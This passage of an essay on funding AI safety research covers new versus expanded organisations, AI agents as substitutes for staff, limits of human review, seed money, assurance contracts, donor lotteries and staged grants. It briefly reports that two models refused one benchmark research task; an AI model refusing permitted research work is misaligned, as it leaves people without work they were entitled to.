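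Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research, wrote in reply to the post that new organisations often brought complications that other grants did not, particularly when the founders were young. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher standard for helping someone start an organisation than for paying for the same person's training. Her reply reveals a gap in Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost when a new organisation fails. A failed group may take up only a few months of its junior members' time, but it also takes up the time of a grantmaker and perhaps a mentor, who are both scarce.

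Enlarging existing organisations also has difficulties. After talking to several organisations, another reader concluded that growth was harder than it looked, because large groups took longer to change direction and one team's mistake could damage the reputation of the others. The reader had previously assumed that enlarging was better, because a larger organisation already has managers and accounts.

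Evidence since 2023 supports Hobbhahn on some points and weakens his case on others. The low acceptance rates for fellowships suggest that the field still turns away many capable people. Hobbhahn also named work on singular learning theory by "Jesse" (Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus) as worth at least $500,000 for a year, and Timaeus later won much larger grants. But Hobbhahn was no longer worried about finding operations staff, whereas Zurek now lists operations among the hardest posts to fill.

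Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has also come closer to his view and now considers it part of its job to create organisations it thinks should exist. It looks for founders especially among staff at the leading AI companies, who are more likely to have the experience Cotra worried about. Muehlhauser reports that it has often succeeded by searching beyond its own contacts. Zurek found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, but guesses that the field could use more of them. Zurek also suspects a shortage of leaders for existing organisations, which would be hard to see from outside because a researcher may take over out of duty when nobody else will.

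The choice between starting new organisations and expanding existing ones depends on which people are hardest to find. Five groups of eight need five directors and five people to run operations, while one group of forty needs one of each but more managers between the director and the researchers. New groups can therefore absorb more money if founders are available and good managers are not, and existing groups can absorb more if the reverse is true.

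### Can computing and AI agents take the place of new staff?

A donor can also fund work that requires no new staff. Coefficient Giving encourages organisations to ask for larger computing budgets, and AI agents can now do much of the work of designing and running experiments. An organisation could therefore spend more within weeks, without waiting to hire.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt could use one specialised chip for up to 40 hours. The benchmark used the best human attempt at each task, with 24 experts taking part in all.

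The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. An organisation could buy about 32 AI attempts for the price of one expert attempt.

Thirty-two attempts at once are less useful than one attempt that lasts 32 times as long, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can learn from each before planning the next. Simultaneous attempts may also duplicate work. Economists often allow for this by assuming that research output is proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research effort at one time and λ is below 1 if some of it is duplicated. With 32 times the effort, output is 32 times as large if λ is 1, but only about 5.7 times as large if λ is 0.5.

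An organisation with 32 agents working on separate problems will have a λ closer to 1 than one with 32 agents working on the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn ran one experiment at a time in each attempt, so their results do not measure how quickly the gains from simultaneous work diminish.

They did test having a model think for longer between experiments. With an older model, Opus 5.0, this raised the total cost by 53% and efficiency with computing time by 38%. In the power function that Fortin and Currie used, this would be an exponent of about 0.76, which means diminishing returns. But the confidence interval runs from a 14% loss of efficiency to a 118% gain, so returns could also be increasing. Opus 5.5 did about as well for less money, so switching models was a better use of funds than having the older one think for longer.

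Extra computing also helps more when the models are better. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21% of attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, did so in 43%. An organisation that found little use for a larger computing budget a year ago may therefore benefit from one now.

The tasks were easier to automate than much AI safety research, because each could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

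None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, but none of the human experts' solutions did either, which weakens this as evidence against AI researchers.

Automated research has fixed costs too, including engineers to run the agents and secure systems to contain them. It also requires access to suitable models, which money cannot always buy. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reports that several AI companies have given it model access and free usage for its research. This reduces its need for donations but gives the companies some control over how much it can do. Models can also refuse tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks in TasteVal.

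### Human checking as the limit

People still have to check the agents' results. Suppose the organisation with eight researchers spends $0.4 million a year on engineers and secure systems for AI agents. Each study the agents produce then costs $5,000, and each researcher can check two studies a week, or 100 a year.

| Yearly spending on AI research | Studies produced | Studies checked | Checked studies added by the last $1M |
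|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2.4 million | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| $4.4 million | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| $6.4 million | 1,200 | 800 | 0 |

Spending achieves nothing until it covers the organisation's fixed cost. After that, each extra dollar has the same return until spending reaches $4.4 million, when the researchers have no time to check more studies and the organisation has to hire again. Another researcher costs $250,000 and can check 100 more studies, which cost $500,000 in total to produce. Spending beyond $4.4 million therefore adds 133 checked studies per $1 million, compared with 200 before that point.

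In this example, automation triples the money each new researcher can use, from $250,000 to $750,000, although the organisation still needs to hire. An organisation that can recruit only four suitable people in a year could use another $3 million instead of $1 million.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking will be harder than such an example suggests, because some tasks have no clear standard of success and people systematically misjudge them. One such task is deciding whether a model's good behaviour in tests means it will behave well in use. Researchers can't settle this by releasing a dangerous model and seeing what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

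Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for. And because agents work so fast, reviewers may feel pressure to hurry, which would make them check less carefully just as the need for checking grows. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the errors, but in AI safety a company might release a dangerous system before that happens.

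A large number of studies can also create false confidence. Suppose each of ten studies is twice as likely to give a reassuring result if a model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results multiply the odds that the model is safe by 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may multiply the odds by only 2, as a single study would. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, so the tenth study may add almost no evidence, even when a person has checked it and found no fault.

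Bowkis and colleagues describe what could go wrong but did not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors. They do not oppose automation, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, is at Resolution, which expects to rely on it.

AI systems might eventually do the checking as well, but their judgement of safety research still seems poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 77%. The test was small, so that gap is uncertain, and agreement does not prove that the researchers were right.

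People's judgement was also less reliable than the 77% suggests, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly and gave clearly different scores. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Two reviewers who confer may therefore be more useful than two who work separately, but they spend more time on each study, so the organisation can check fewer studies.

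How much computing an organisation can use well depends on how easily it can check the results. Bowkis and colleagues give mathematical proofs and code for experiments as examples of work with clear standards. A group of mathematicians whose proofs a computer can verify could spend a great deal on AI agents before running out of reviewers, though they would still have to judge whether a theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems. A group that assesses whether a new model is safe to release would run out of reviewers much sooner, and might gain more from another senior researcher than from a thousand more experiments.

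## How should donors divide money when returns first rise and then fall?

The usual rule is to give each dollar to the organisation where its marginal return is highest. If all the organisations have diminishing returns, this rule produces the best division. The donor funds the best organisation until its marginal return falls to that of the next best, then funds both, and continues this way until the money runs out. The next dollar would then achieve the same at every funded organisation, so moving a dollar from one to another would gain nothing.

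The rule takes little planning to follow because a donor only has to know what the next dollar would do. Several donors can apply it without consulting each other, provided they can see what the others have given and roughly agree about what is useful. Both advantages disappear when returns rise at first, because the first dollars may achieve nothing until more are given.

### Neglectedness and the logarithmic model

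Effective altruists, who try to work out where donations do the most good, often favour neglected problems, meaning those on which people have so far spent little. The argument for doing so relies on a particular returns function. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of spending, so that the total good done is

R(x) = S × T × ln(x)

where x is total spending on the problem, S is the value of solving all of it, and T measures how easily money solves it. The marginal return is then S × T / x. The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness, with neglectedness defined as 1/x. If two problems are equal in scale and tractability but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million, the next dollar achieves ten times as much on the first.

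The tenfold advantage comes from assuming that progress grows with the logarithm of spending. If progress grew with the square root of spending instead, the next dollar would achieve only about 3.2 times as much on the neglected problem. Neglectedness is a good sign under any form of diminishing returns, but how good a sign depends on how fast returns diminish.

In the logarithmic model, the only funder of two problems should divide its money between them in proportion to S × T. If it has $9 million and the first problem is twice as important as the second, it should spend $6 million on the first and $3 million on the second. A small change in the funder's judgment of importance changes this split only slightly. If it later decides that the first problem is 2.2 times as important, that problem's share rises to about $6.2 million.

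The model does not fit an organisation that is just starting. As x approaches zero, S × T / x grows without limit, which implies that the first dollar is the most valuable. But if the organisation has a fixed cost, the first dollar buys no research. A problem can therefore be so neglected that a small gift does nothing for it.

### Where the marginal rule fails

The invented organisation from earlier has fixed costs of $0.5 million a year, a cost of $0.25 million per researcher, and gains from exchanging ideas until it has twelve researchers. A funder could either start it or give to an established group that produces 4 units of research per $1 million, however much it receives. The next dollar achieves more at the established group, because the new organisation's first $0.5 million produces nothing. A funder who followed the marginal rule would therefore give an entire $3.5 million budget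 to the established group and get 14.0 units, even though the same money would have produced 18.6 units at the new organisation.

With only $2 million, the established group is the better choice because it would produce 8.0 units, compared with 7.5 from a new organisation of six researchers. With $2.25 million, the new organisation could afford a seventh researcher and would produce more than the established group would with the same money. The funder should therefore give the new organisation either nothing or at least $2.25 million, but cannot work this out by considering one dollar at a time.

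A funder with several such projects can compare whole attempts. For each project, the funder multiplies the estimated value of a good but realistic outcome by the estimated chance of success, then divides by the estimated cost of a serious attempt. A $5 million project with a 20% chance of producing 200 units of value has an expected yield of 8 units per $1 million. A $3 million project with a 90% chance of producing 30 units has an expected yield of 9 units per $1 million, so it ranks first. The method works best when the budget is several times the cost of a typical attempt. Otherwise, the top project may use up most of the money and leave too little for any other.

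### One organisation or several

With $3.5 million to spend on new organisations, a funder could pay for one with twelve researchers or two with five each. The single organisation is clearly the better choice, since it yields 18.6 units and the two small ones yield 12.0 together. Splitting the money means paying a second set of fixed costs, and it leaves each researcher with four colleagues to talk to instead of eleven.

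With $7 million, concentration can go too far.

| Division of $7 million | Total output |
|---|---|
| One organisation of 26 researchers | 29.8 |
| Two organisations of 12 | 37.2 |
| Three organisations, of 8, 7 and 7 | 29.0 |
| Four organisations of 5 | 24.0 |

Average output peaks at twelve researchers, so splitting $7 million between two organisations of that size produces at least as much as any other division. A funder should therefore bring each organisation it funds close to the size at which its average return is highest before starting another, and should not keep enlarging one far beyond that size.

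Budgets that do not divide evenly are harder to allocate. After paying for an organisation of twelve, a funder with $5 million has $1.5 million left. Six more researchers at the same organisation would add 4.8 units, while a new organisation of four would add 4.6, so enlarging the first is slightly better. With another $250,000, the new organisation would have five researchers and add 6.0 units, compared with 5.6 from enlarging the first. The best division changes from one organisation of eighteen, at $5 million, to one of twelve and one of five, at $5.25 million. A funder who had already built the organisation of eighteen would have to dismiss six researchers to make this change, which would not be sensible for a 5% increase in budget. If more money is likely to come soon, it may be better to keep the first organisation at twelve and save for a second.

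Studies of grant size tend to support spreading money more widely than this example does, but they mostly cover established laboratories, whose universities had already paid many of the fixed costs.

### Unequal organisations and unknown thresholds

Two organisations are rarely equally good. Suppose the second one's researchers cost the same as the first's but get less done. Another $3.5 million would expand the first organisation from 12 researchers to 26 and add 11.2 units. A second organisation of 12 would add 18.6 units if it were just as good, so it would need to be only about 60% as productive to match the gain from expanding the first. At 70%, it would add 13.0 units and still be the better use of the money.

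Near this break-even point, a small change in the funder's opinion greatly changes how much the second organisation should get. If the funder thinks it is 59% as good as the first, it should get nothing, and at 61% it should get $3.5 million. In the logarithmic model, the same change would alter the budget only slightly. But the funder would lose very little by choosing wrongly, because the two options produce almost the same amount of research. Long investigation is more worthwhile when the second organisation could plausibly be either 30% or 90% as good as the first.

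The funder may also not know the best size. The gains from exchange might run out at six researchers instead of twelve. In that case, $7 million would produce 24.6 units if spent on two organisations of twelve and 25.7 if spent on three of 8, 7 and 7, so choosing two would lose 1.1 units. If the gains do continue to twelve, choosing three would lose 8.2 units. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely should therefore fund two organisations.

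Making organisations too large loses little output in this example because each researcher beyond the best size still adds 0.8 units. If each added only 0.2, and increasing returns ended at six researchers, choosing two organisations instead of three would lose 5.9 units. The amount that extra staff add beyond the best size therefore matters about as much as the best size itself.

Not knowing the threshold can also change how many projects a donor should fund. For example, a donor could fund two copies of the experiment in the opening example, each worth 100 units if it succeeds. The expected output of each copy is 10 units with a grant of $1 million, 30 with $2 million, 70 with $3 million, 90 with $4 million and 100 with $5 million.

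| Budget | Expected output with all the money in one experiment | Expected output with the best split between two |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 70 | 40 |
| $4 million | 90 | 80 |
| $5 million | 100 | 100 |
| $6 million | 100 | 140 |

Expected output per dollar is highest at $3 million per experiment, so a funder with $6 million should pay for two experiments at that level. If each experiment turns out to need $4 million, the funder should fully fund one and use the other $2 million elsewhere.

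A funder with little idea of what an experiment costs has less reason to put all its money into one experiment than a funder who knows the cost is about $8 million. If the threshold lies between $1 million and $16 million, the wider range considered earlier, one experiment given $8 million has a 75% chance of success. Two experiments given $4 million apiece each have a 50% chance, so their combined expected output is 100 units instead of 75.

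### When no donor wants to give first

A single funder can fund an organisation adequately on its own, but several smaller donors have to choose the same organisation. Suppose seven foundations have $500,000 each. If each starts a different organisation, all seven pay their fixed costs and none can hire a researcher. If all seven fund the same one, it has twelve researchers and produces 18.6 units.

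Donors can agree on the best organisation and still fail to fund it. Suppose an institute needs $3.5 million to open, and each of the seven foundations would pay up to $800,000 to make that happen. Each would gain by paying $500,000 if the other six did the same. But a foundation that expects the others to give nothing would have to pay the full $3.5 million itself, so it gives nothing either. All seven giving nothing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no foundation can do better by changing only its own choice.

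Andreoni, in *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fundraising*, shows that this problem can arise when a standard model of charitable giving includes fixed costs. His solution is seed money, a gift that the charity secures and announces before asking everyone else. In the example, a seed gift of $2.7 million leaves $800,000 to raise. Any one foundation would pay that rather than lose the institute, so it is no longer a stable outcome for all of them to give nothing. After a seed gift of $1 million, no foundation would pay the remaining $2.5 million alone, so the institute could still go unfunded.

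The lead gift needed in this example is 77% of the total, more than professional fundraisers usually recommend. One manual advises charities to secure 40–50% of the goal before starting a public campaign, and other experts suggest as little as 20%.

A large enough funder can avoid the problem by paying all of this institute's costs, as Coefficient Giving easily could. But if Coefficient Giving would have covered the full $3.5 million anyway, a smaller donor's gift of $500,000 doesn't make the institute any larger. It frees $500,000 for Coefficient Giving's next-best grant, so the gift achieves whatever that grant achieves.

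### An experiment with seed money

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested the theory during a University of Central Florida campaign to raise money for a new environmental policy centre. In late 1999 they wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help pay for a separate $3,000 computer.

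The letters were identical except for two details. Each said the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost. Half also promised to return donations if the group missed its target, while the others said the centre would use the money for other expenses.

| Share of cost already raised | Amount still needed | Given without a refund offer | Given with a refund offer | Households that gave | Average gift |
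|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% | $16 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% | $26 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% | $40 |

The two groups with the most seed money gave 5.6 times as much as the two with the least. More households gave, and their average gift was larger. Only the groups with 67% seed money reached their targets.

Each additional dollar of seed money came with about 79 cents more from the households. List and Lucking-Reiley note that a fundraiser who had to provide the seed money would not have recovered it. A lead donor who wants the computer bought does better, because both the seed money and the additional gifts go towards it. But the experiment did not track the households' other giving, so some of the 79 cents may be money they would otherwise have given to other charities.

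The results do not fit Andreoni's explanation very well. In his model, donations should stay at zero until the seed money reaches a critical level, then jump high enough to meet the target. Instead, donations rose steadily, and people gave even when their group was far from its target. In the groups whose letters promised refunds, donations also rose from $379 to $1,775 as seed money increased, even though a refund should already have removed the fear of giving towards a computer that nobody else would help buy.

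List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may take seed money as a sign that a charity is good. Seed money for AI safety organisations might attract other donors for the same reason, but this helps only if the first donor has investigated carefully.

The largest gift in the experiment was $250. Foundations giving $500,000 can ask an organisation for its budget and call the other donors, so they may learn much less from seed money than the Florida households did.

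### Refundable pledges

A refundable pledge commits a donor to pay only if total pledges reach a set amount, as on crowdfunding sites. Economists call this a subscription game, or a contribution game if donors do not get their money back when the total falls short (Malueg 2009).

Tabarrok (1998) argues in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* that the refund solves only part of the problem. In his example, the people of a town must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood, and a lower dike is useless. They may stay at home because they fear that too few others will work and their own effort will be wasted, which is the assurance problem. They may also stay at home because they hope to be protected by other people's work, which is free riding.

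If the mayor promises to start only when enough people have volunteered, nobody has to fear wasted effort, but people may still leave the work to others. The mayor can prevent this by starting only if everyone volunteers, which makes each person essential. Even then, a townsperson who expects somebody else to refuse has no reason to volunteer, so the dike may never get built. Bagnoli and Lipman reached a more optimistic conclusion, finding that refundable pledges get a project funded whenever it is worth funding, provided that donors avoid certain implausible strategies.

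Charitable foundations can free ride too. Even a foundation that cares only about the institute's research would prefer other donors to pay for it, because the foundation could then spend its own $500,000 on something else.

In Florida, the refund offer raised total donations by 21%. It did not persuade more people to give, but the average gift was larger. The offer still left the centre with less to spend, because two of the three refund groups missed their targets and the centre had to return their cheques. It kept $1,775 from the refund groups and all $2,492 from the groups without refunds.

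The choice of target matters because an organisation that misses it has to release every donor from their pledge. Suppose the invented organisation asks for $3.5 million and receives pledges of $3 million. It loses money that would have paid for ten researchers and produced 14.5 units. A better minimum is the smallest budget at which the organisation would produce more than the donors' best alternative would with the same money. If donors could get 4 units per $1 million elsewhere, that minimum is $2.25 million, enough for seven researchers. The organisation can still say it hopes for $3.5 million.

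Pledges also delay hiring. A new organisation cannot safely offer anyone a job until the target is met, and a candidate may accept another post in the meantime. A lead gift paid at the beginning lets the organisation start hiring before then.

The all-or-nothing problem may be less severe when donors do not know a project's exact cost. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, this uncertainty leads to a single equilibrium instead of several. Donors cannot be sure that a total is too low to matter, so an extra dollar may still raise the chance of success.

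### Paying donors if the campaign fails

Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which adds a bonus to the refund. His essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives the example of a project that costs $800 and would be worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur promises to carry it out if all ten pay $80, and otherwise to pay $5 to everyone who signed.

Someone who expects the contract to fail should sign to collect $5. Someone who expects the other nine to sign should also sign, because signing gains a project worth $100 for $80, while refusing gains nothing. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, so the project can no longer fail just because people expect it to. The essay also reports an experiment in which Cason and Zubrickas found that refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods.

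A sponsor might offer each of the seven foundations a $10,000 bonus for pledging $500,000, payable only if at least one of the others refuses. If one refuses, the sponsor owes the other six a total of $60,000. This is far less than the $2.7 million lead gift, but the young organisation may not have $60,000 to risk, so another donor would probably have to take on the liability.

The contract works this well only if the organiser knows that everyone values the project at more than their payment. A foundation that values the institute at $400,000 would refuse to pay $500,000 if it expected the other six to sign. When people's valuations are uncertain, Tabarrok requires only some of them to sign. In one of his examples, there are many people, each equally likely to value the project at any amount from zero to a fixed maximum, and the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time.

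It also raises little money from a large group. Tabarrok thought that the entrepreneur's expected profit would grow in proportion to the number of people. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* corrects the calculation and finds that it grows only with the square root. If the maximum valuation is $1 and the project costs nothing to carry out, the expected profit is

√N / (4√(π/2))

where N is the number of people. That is about $2 from 100 people, to whom the project is worth $50 in total, and about $4 from 400 people, to whom it is worth $200.

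People pay because their own signature might decide whether the project goes ahead. The chance that exactly the required number will sign is about 8% with 100 people and only 4% with 400. A reader of the post who has written on the subject adds that a contract with the bonus is no more profitable than an ordinary contract with the same terms.

Dominant assurance contracts therefore look better suited to seven foundations than to thousands of small donors, because a fundraiser can talk to seven foundations and roughly estimate what each would pay. But such a small group could also meet and agree on a plan without needing a bonus.

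### Donor lotteries

Small donors also have increasing returns, because choosing a good grant takes about as much work for $1,000 as for $100,000. *Donor lotteries* (Shulman, 2016) proposes that they pool their money and draw one person at random to decide where all of it goes. If 100 people each put in $1,000, each gets a 1% chance of directing $100,000. If choosing a grant takes 50 hours, the lottery cuts their total work from 5,000 hours to 50, because only the winner has to choose. The winner can also invite proposals, pay for research, or fund a project too large for any single participant.

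Eighteen people put a total of $45,650 into the first lottery, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, whose $5,050 gave him an 11% chance, won the draw in January 2017. The researcher Paul Christiano ran the lottery through his donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities. The winner could then place a second bet for a chance to direct $100,000.

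Donors can use a lottery even if they disagree about where to give. Suppose each of the seven foundations favours a different new organisation, so a joint pledge is impossible. A foundation that gives its $500,000 to an established group producing 4 units per $1 million gets 2.0 units. If the foundations hold a lottery instead, each has a one-in-seven chance of giving its favourite $3.5 million, which would produce 18.6 units. Its expected output is 2.7 units, even if it thinks the other six choices are worthless.

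Shulman would not recommend lotteries to everyone. A charity with a budget of $50,000 would probably prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000, so its regular donors should keep giving directly. He suggests that small donors use lotteries to aim for between $50,000 and $500,000. A donor who aims for millions risks missing good small opportunities and running into diminishing returns, though Shulman thinks sums that large might make sense for creating new organisations.

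Lotteries never became very popular. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports that the organisation had run 16 since 2018, with total winnings of $4.7 million, and was stopping to concentrate on its giving pledge. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) announced the last one, in which 21 donors put about $109,000 towards a pot of $200,000.

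*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* argues that a lottery picks its grantmaker by luck, whereas a managed fund can choose skilled people and keep them long enough to improve. It suggests that a winner might need about 500 hours to do better than a fund manager. At $60 an hour, that time would cost $30,000, or a fifth of a $150,000 pot, so the winner's grants would have to be at least 20% better than the fund's to be worth the effort. The post also says that the last published account of a winner's decisions came from the 2018–19 lottery, so other donors have had little chance to learn from past winners.

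A reader replied that a lottery is worthwhile even if the winner does no extra research. Someone who would have spent ten hours every year choosing a charity can instead take a 10% chance of directing ten times as much money, and in most years will not have to choose at all. A winner who trusts a managed fund can give it the whole pot. The critic accepted this but worried that winners would overestimate their ability as grantmakers.

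Lotteries are also hard to explain. In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, jefftk (2022) thinks that many friends who ask where a donor gave this year will conclude that the donor gambled the money away. He also doubts that winners would do much more research. He once gave enough each year to justify a lot of research, as a lottery winner would, but he did little, and what he learned did not change where he gave. If most winners are like him, lotteries save donors time but do little to improve their grants.

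## When should a young organisation be given more money?

The rules for dividing money between organisations assume that a funder knows roughly how good each one is, which is seldom true of a young organisation. The funder can pay for a large expansion at once or use staged funding, which means giving the money in instalments that each depend on the results of the earlier ones. The first instalment pays for a small piece of research, and the results help the funder decide whether to pay for the expansion.

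### Paying to find out

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, usually invest in stages. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries that did more research and had fewer physical assets, and they kept the option to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public. A research nonprofit owns almost nothing that could be sold if it closed, so by the same reasoning its funders should watch its results closely.

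Investors also have trouble predicting success. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave companies when they first invested in them. The correlation between scores and eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in returns. The firm had chosen to fund all of these companies, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless cases than at ranking promising ones.

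Kerr and colleagues give an example of how a test can make a losing project worthwhile by showing when to drop it. The project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%, while a bad result would mean that the project cannot work. Nine times out of ten, the result is bad and the test saves the $110. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after paying for it. The test is therefore worth up to a tenth of $890, or $89.

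Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) explain in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that the value of a test depends on its price and on how much it reveals. In their version of the example, the project costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, which justifies a test costing up to $8.9 million. If the test cost $5.5 million, the project could cost up to $45 million and still be worth attempting. Cheaper tests therefore let a funder consider much larger commitments.

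Short pilot grants can distort what a funder supports. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as tests became cheaper in some industries, investment shifted towards ideas whose prospects can be judged quickly and away from complex technologies. An AI safety funder that relies on six-month pilots might similarly end up with many groups that test existing models and few that work on theory, even if it thinks theory is just as important.

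### Grants have no price

When a startup raises more money, new investors decide what to pay for its shares, and they lose their own money if they pay too much. A nonprofit's second grant sets no such price. Its size shows the budget the funder approved, and the funder has to judge for itself what the research is worth. To estimate the return on Timaeus's early grants, Manifund had to treat a later grant as if it were a share price.

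Venture capital firms often bring new investors into each round so that outsiders assess the company. Kerr and colleagues compare this to the outside reviews that universities commission before giving an academic a permanent post. Large corporations find it harder to stop a failing project, because its managers have careers to protect and because the company can always find a little more money, which economists call a soft budget constraint.

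In this respect, a foundation is more like a large corporation than a venture capital firm, because a failed grant does not reduce its income and the grantmaker who recommended the first grant may not want to admit a mistake. Asking reviewers who had no part in the first decision partly helps, but Open Philanthropy's experience with MIRI shows that even a thorough review can leave a funder very uncertain about whether to give more.

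### An invented expansion

Suppose a funder thinks a young team has a 30% chance of being good. Expanding it would cost $10 million. If the team is good, the expansion will produce research the funder values at $30 million, and otherwise it will produce nothing. Expanding at once would yield research worth $9 million on average, $1 million less than it costs.

The funder could first pay for a $1 million pilot that 80% of good teams and 20% of bad ones would pass. Of every 100 such teams, 30 are good and 70 are bad, so 24 good teams and 14 bad ones pass. Expanding these 38 teams costs $380 million and produces research worth $720 million. After the $100 million cost of the pilots, the funder gains $240 million, or $2.4 million per team piloted.

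Now suppose the pilot is too small for a team to show what it can do. For example, it might pay for three people when the work needs six, so that only 40% of good teams pass. The funder then spends $100 million on pilots and $260 million on expanding 12 good teams and 14 bad ones, and gets research worth $360 million, so the plan's net value is zero. If a $3 million pilot pays for all six people and restores the 80% pass rate, the plan's net value rises to $0.4 million per team.

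| Plan | Good teams that pass | Bad teams that pass | Value per team at a 30% chance of being good | Chance of being good at which this pilot beats both expanding at once and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | – | – | −$1.0 million | – |
| $1 million pilot, large enough | 80% | 20% | +$2.4 million | 17–58% |
| $1 million pilot, too small | 40% | 20% | 0 | 30–35% |
| $3 million pilot, large enough | 80% | 20% | +$0.4 million | 28–42% |

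The last column shows that a pilot is useful only when the funder is unsure. With the best of these pilots, a funder who gives the team less than a 17% chance should turn the team down, and one who gives it more than a 58% chance should expand it immediately. The range between these thresholds is much narrower for the expensive pilot, and the pilot that is too small is hardly ever the best choice.

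### When a good team fails the trial

Increasing returns make staged funding harder, because a team below critical mass may do poor work in a trial even if it would do good work at full size. In the hypothetical example, 18 of the 30 good teams fail the small pilot. A team that fails it still has a 24% chance of being good, only slightly lower than before the pilot, compared with about 10% for a team that fails the larger pilot.

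It is better to choose the right size of pilot at the start than to try to correct for a small one later. If the funder lowers the small pilot's pass mark so that 60% of good teams and 40% of bad ones pass, the plan loses $0.2 million per team. Giving the $3 million pilot to teams that failed the small one loses about $0.6 million per team retested.

A cheaper approach is to lend the team what it lacks. An established organisation could host the team for six months, provide an engineer and do its accounts. If this raised the cost of the pilot to $1.5 million and restored the 80% pass rate, the plan would be worth $1.9 million per team. The team could also talk to more colleagues without hiring them.

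The funder can also choose a question that a small pilot can answer. Kerr and colleagues note that investors match each round of funding to one uncertainty, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it. Some uncertainties need a large test. Renewable energy companies often had to build a plant to prove that their technology worked at a reasonable cost, so many venture capitalists stopped funding them. TerraPower, a nuclear company, avoided this problem by simulating its reactor on supercomputers.

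The main argument for Resolution's size is that forty researchers from different fields would solve problems together. Three researchers cannot test that, although they can show in six months whether a method works on a small model. A funder could test part of the argument by paying two existing groups to work on a joint project before anyone merges them.

A team that later impresses funders can do badly even in a fair trial. In 2022, Redwood Research was working on interpretability, which tries to understand the computations inside neural networks. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, two of Redwood's leaders, recall developing a way to score explanations of what a network does, applying it to a range of published explanations, and finding the scores unimpressive. They now think Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all, and should have thought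 harder about what AI safety would need.

A funder who judged Redwood by those results might have stopped funding it and missed its later work on AI control, for which Coefficient Giving now supports it generously. People cite this case because Redwood later did well, so it doesn't show how often weak results come from good teams. But it does suggest looking at how a team handles failure. Redwood's researchers built the measure that exposed the problem and then changed direction, which a weak team would be less likely to do.

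### Will the next instalment arrive?

A successful pilot achieves little if nobody pays for the expansion, a danger that venture capitalists call financing risk. Biotechnology companies face less of it because they can sell a promising early result to a drug company, which pays for the rest of the work. An AI safety nonprofit has no such buyer and only a handful of funders to ask.

In the invented case, the chance to expand the teams that pass the good $1 million pilot is worth $3.4 million per team tested, or $2.4 million after paying for the pilot. If there is a one-in-four chance that the money for expansion will be gone by the time the pilot ends, the $2.4 million falls to about $1.6 million. If the chance of getting the money is below 29%, the pilot is not worth running. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf make the same point by likening financing risk to a less informative test.

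Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but they then give up some of their ability to stop funding it. According to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, this problem is worst for the most novel ventures, which also gain the most from being funded in stages. A funder can avoid part of the problem by setting aside money for the expansion without paying it out. A funder that runs many pilots needs to reserve only enough for the number of teams it expects to pass.

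### Too small, too large or simply weak

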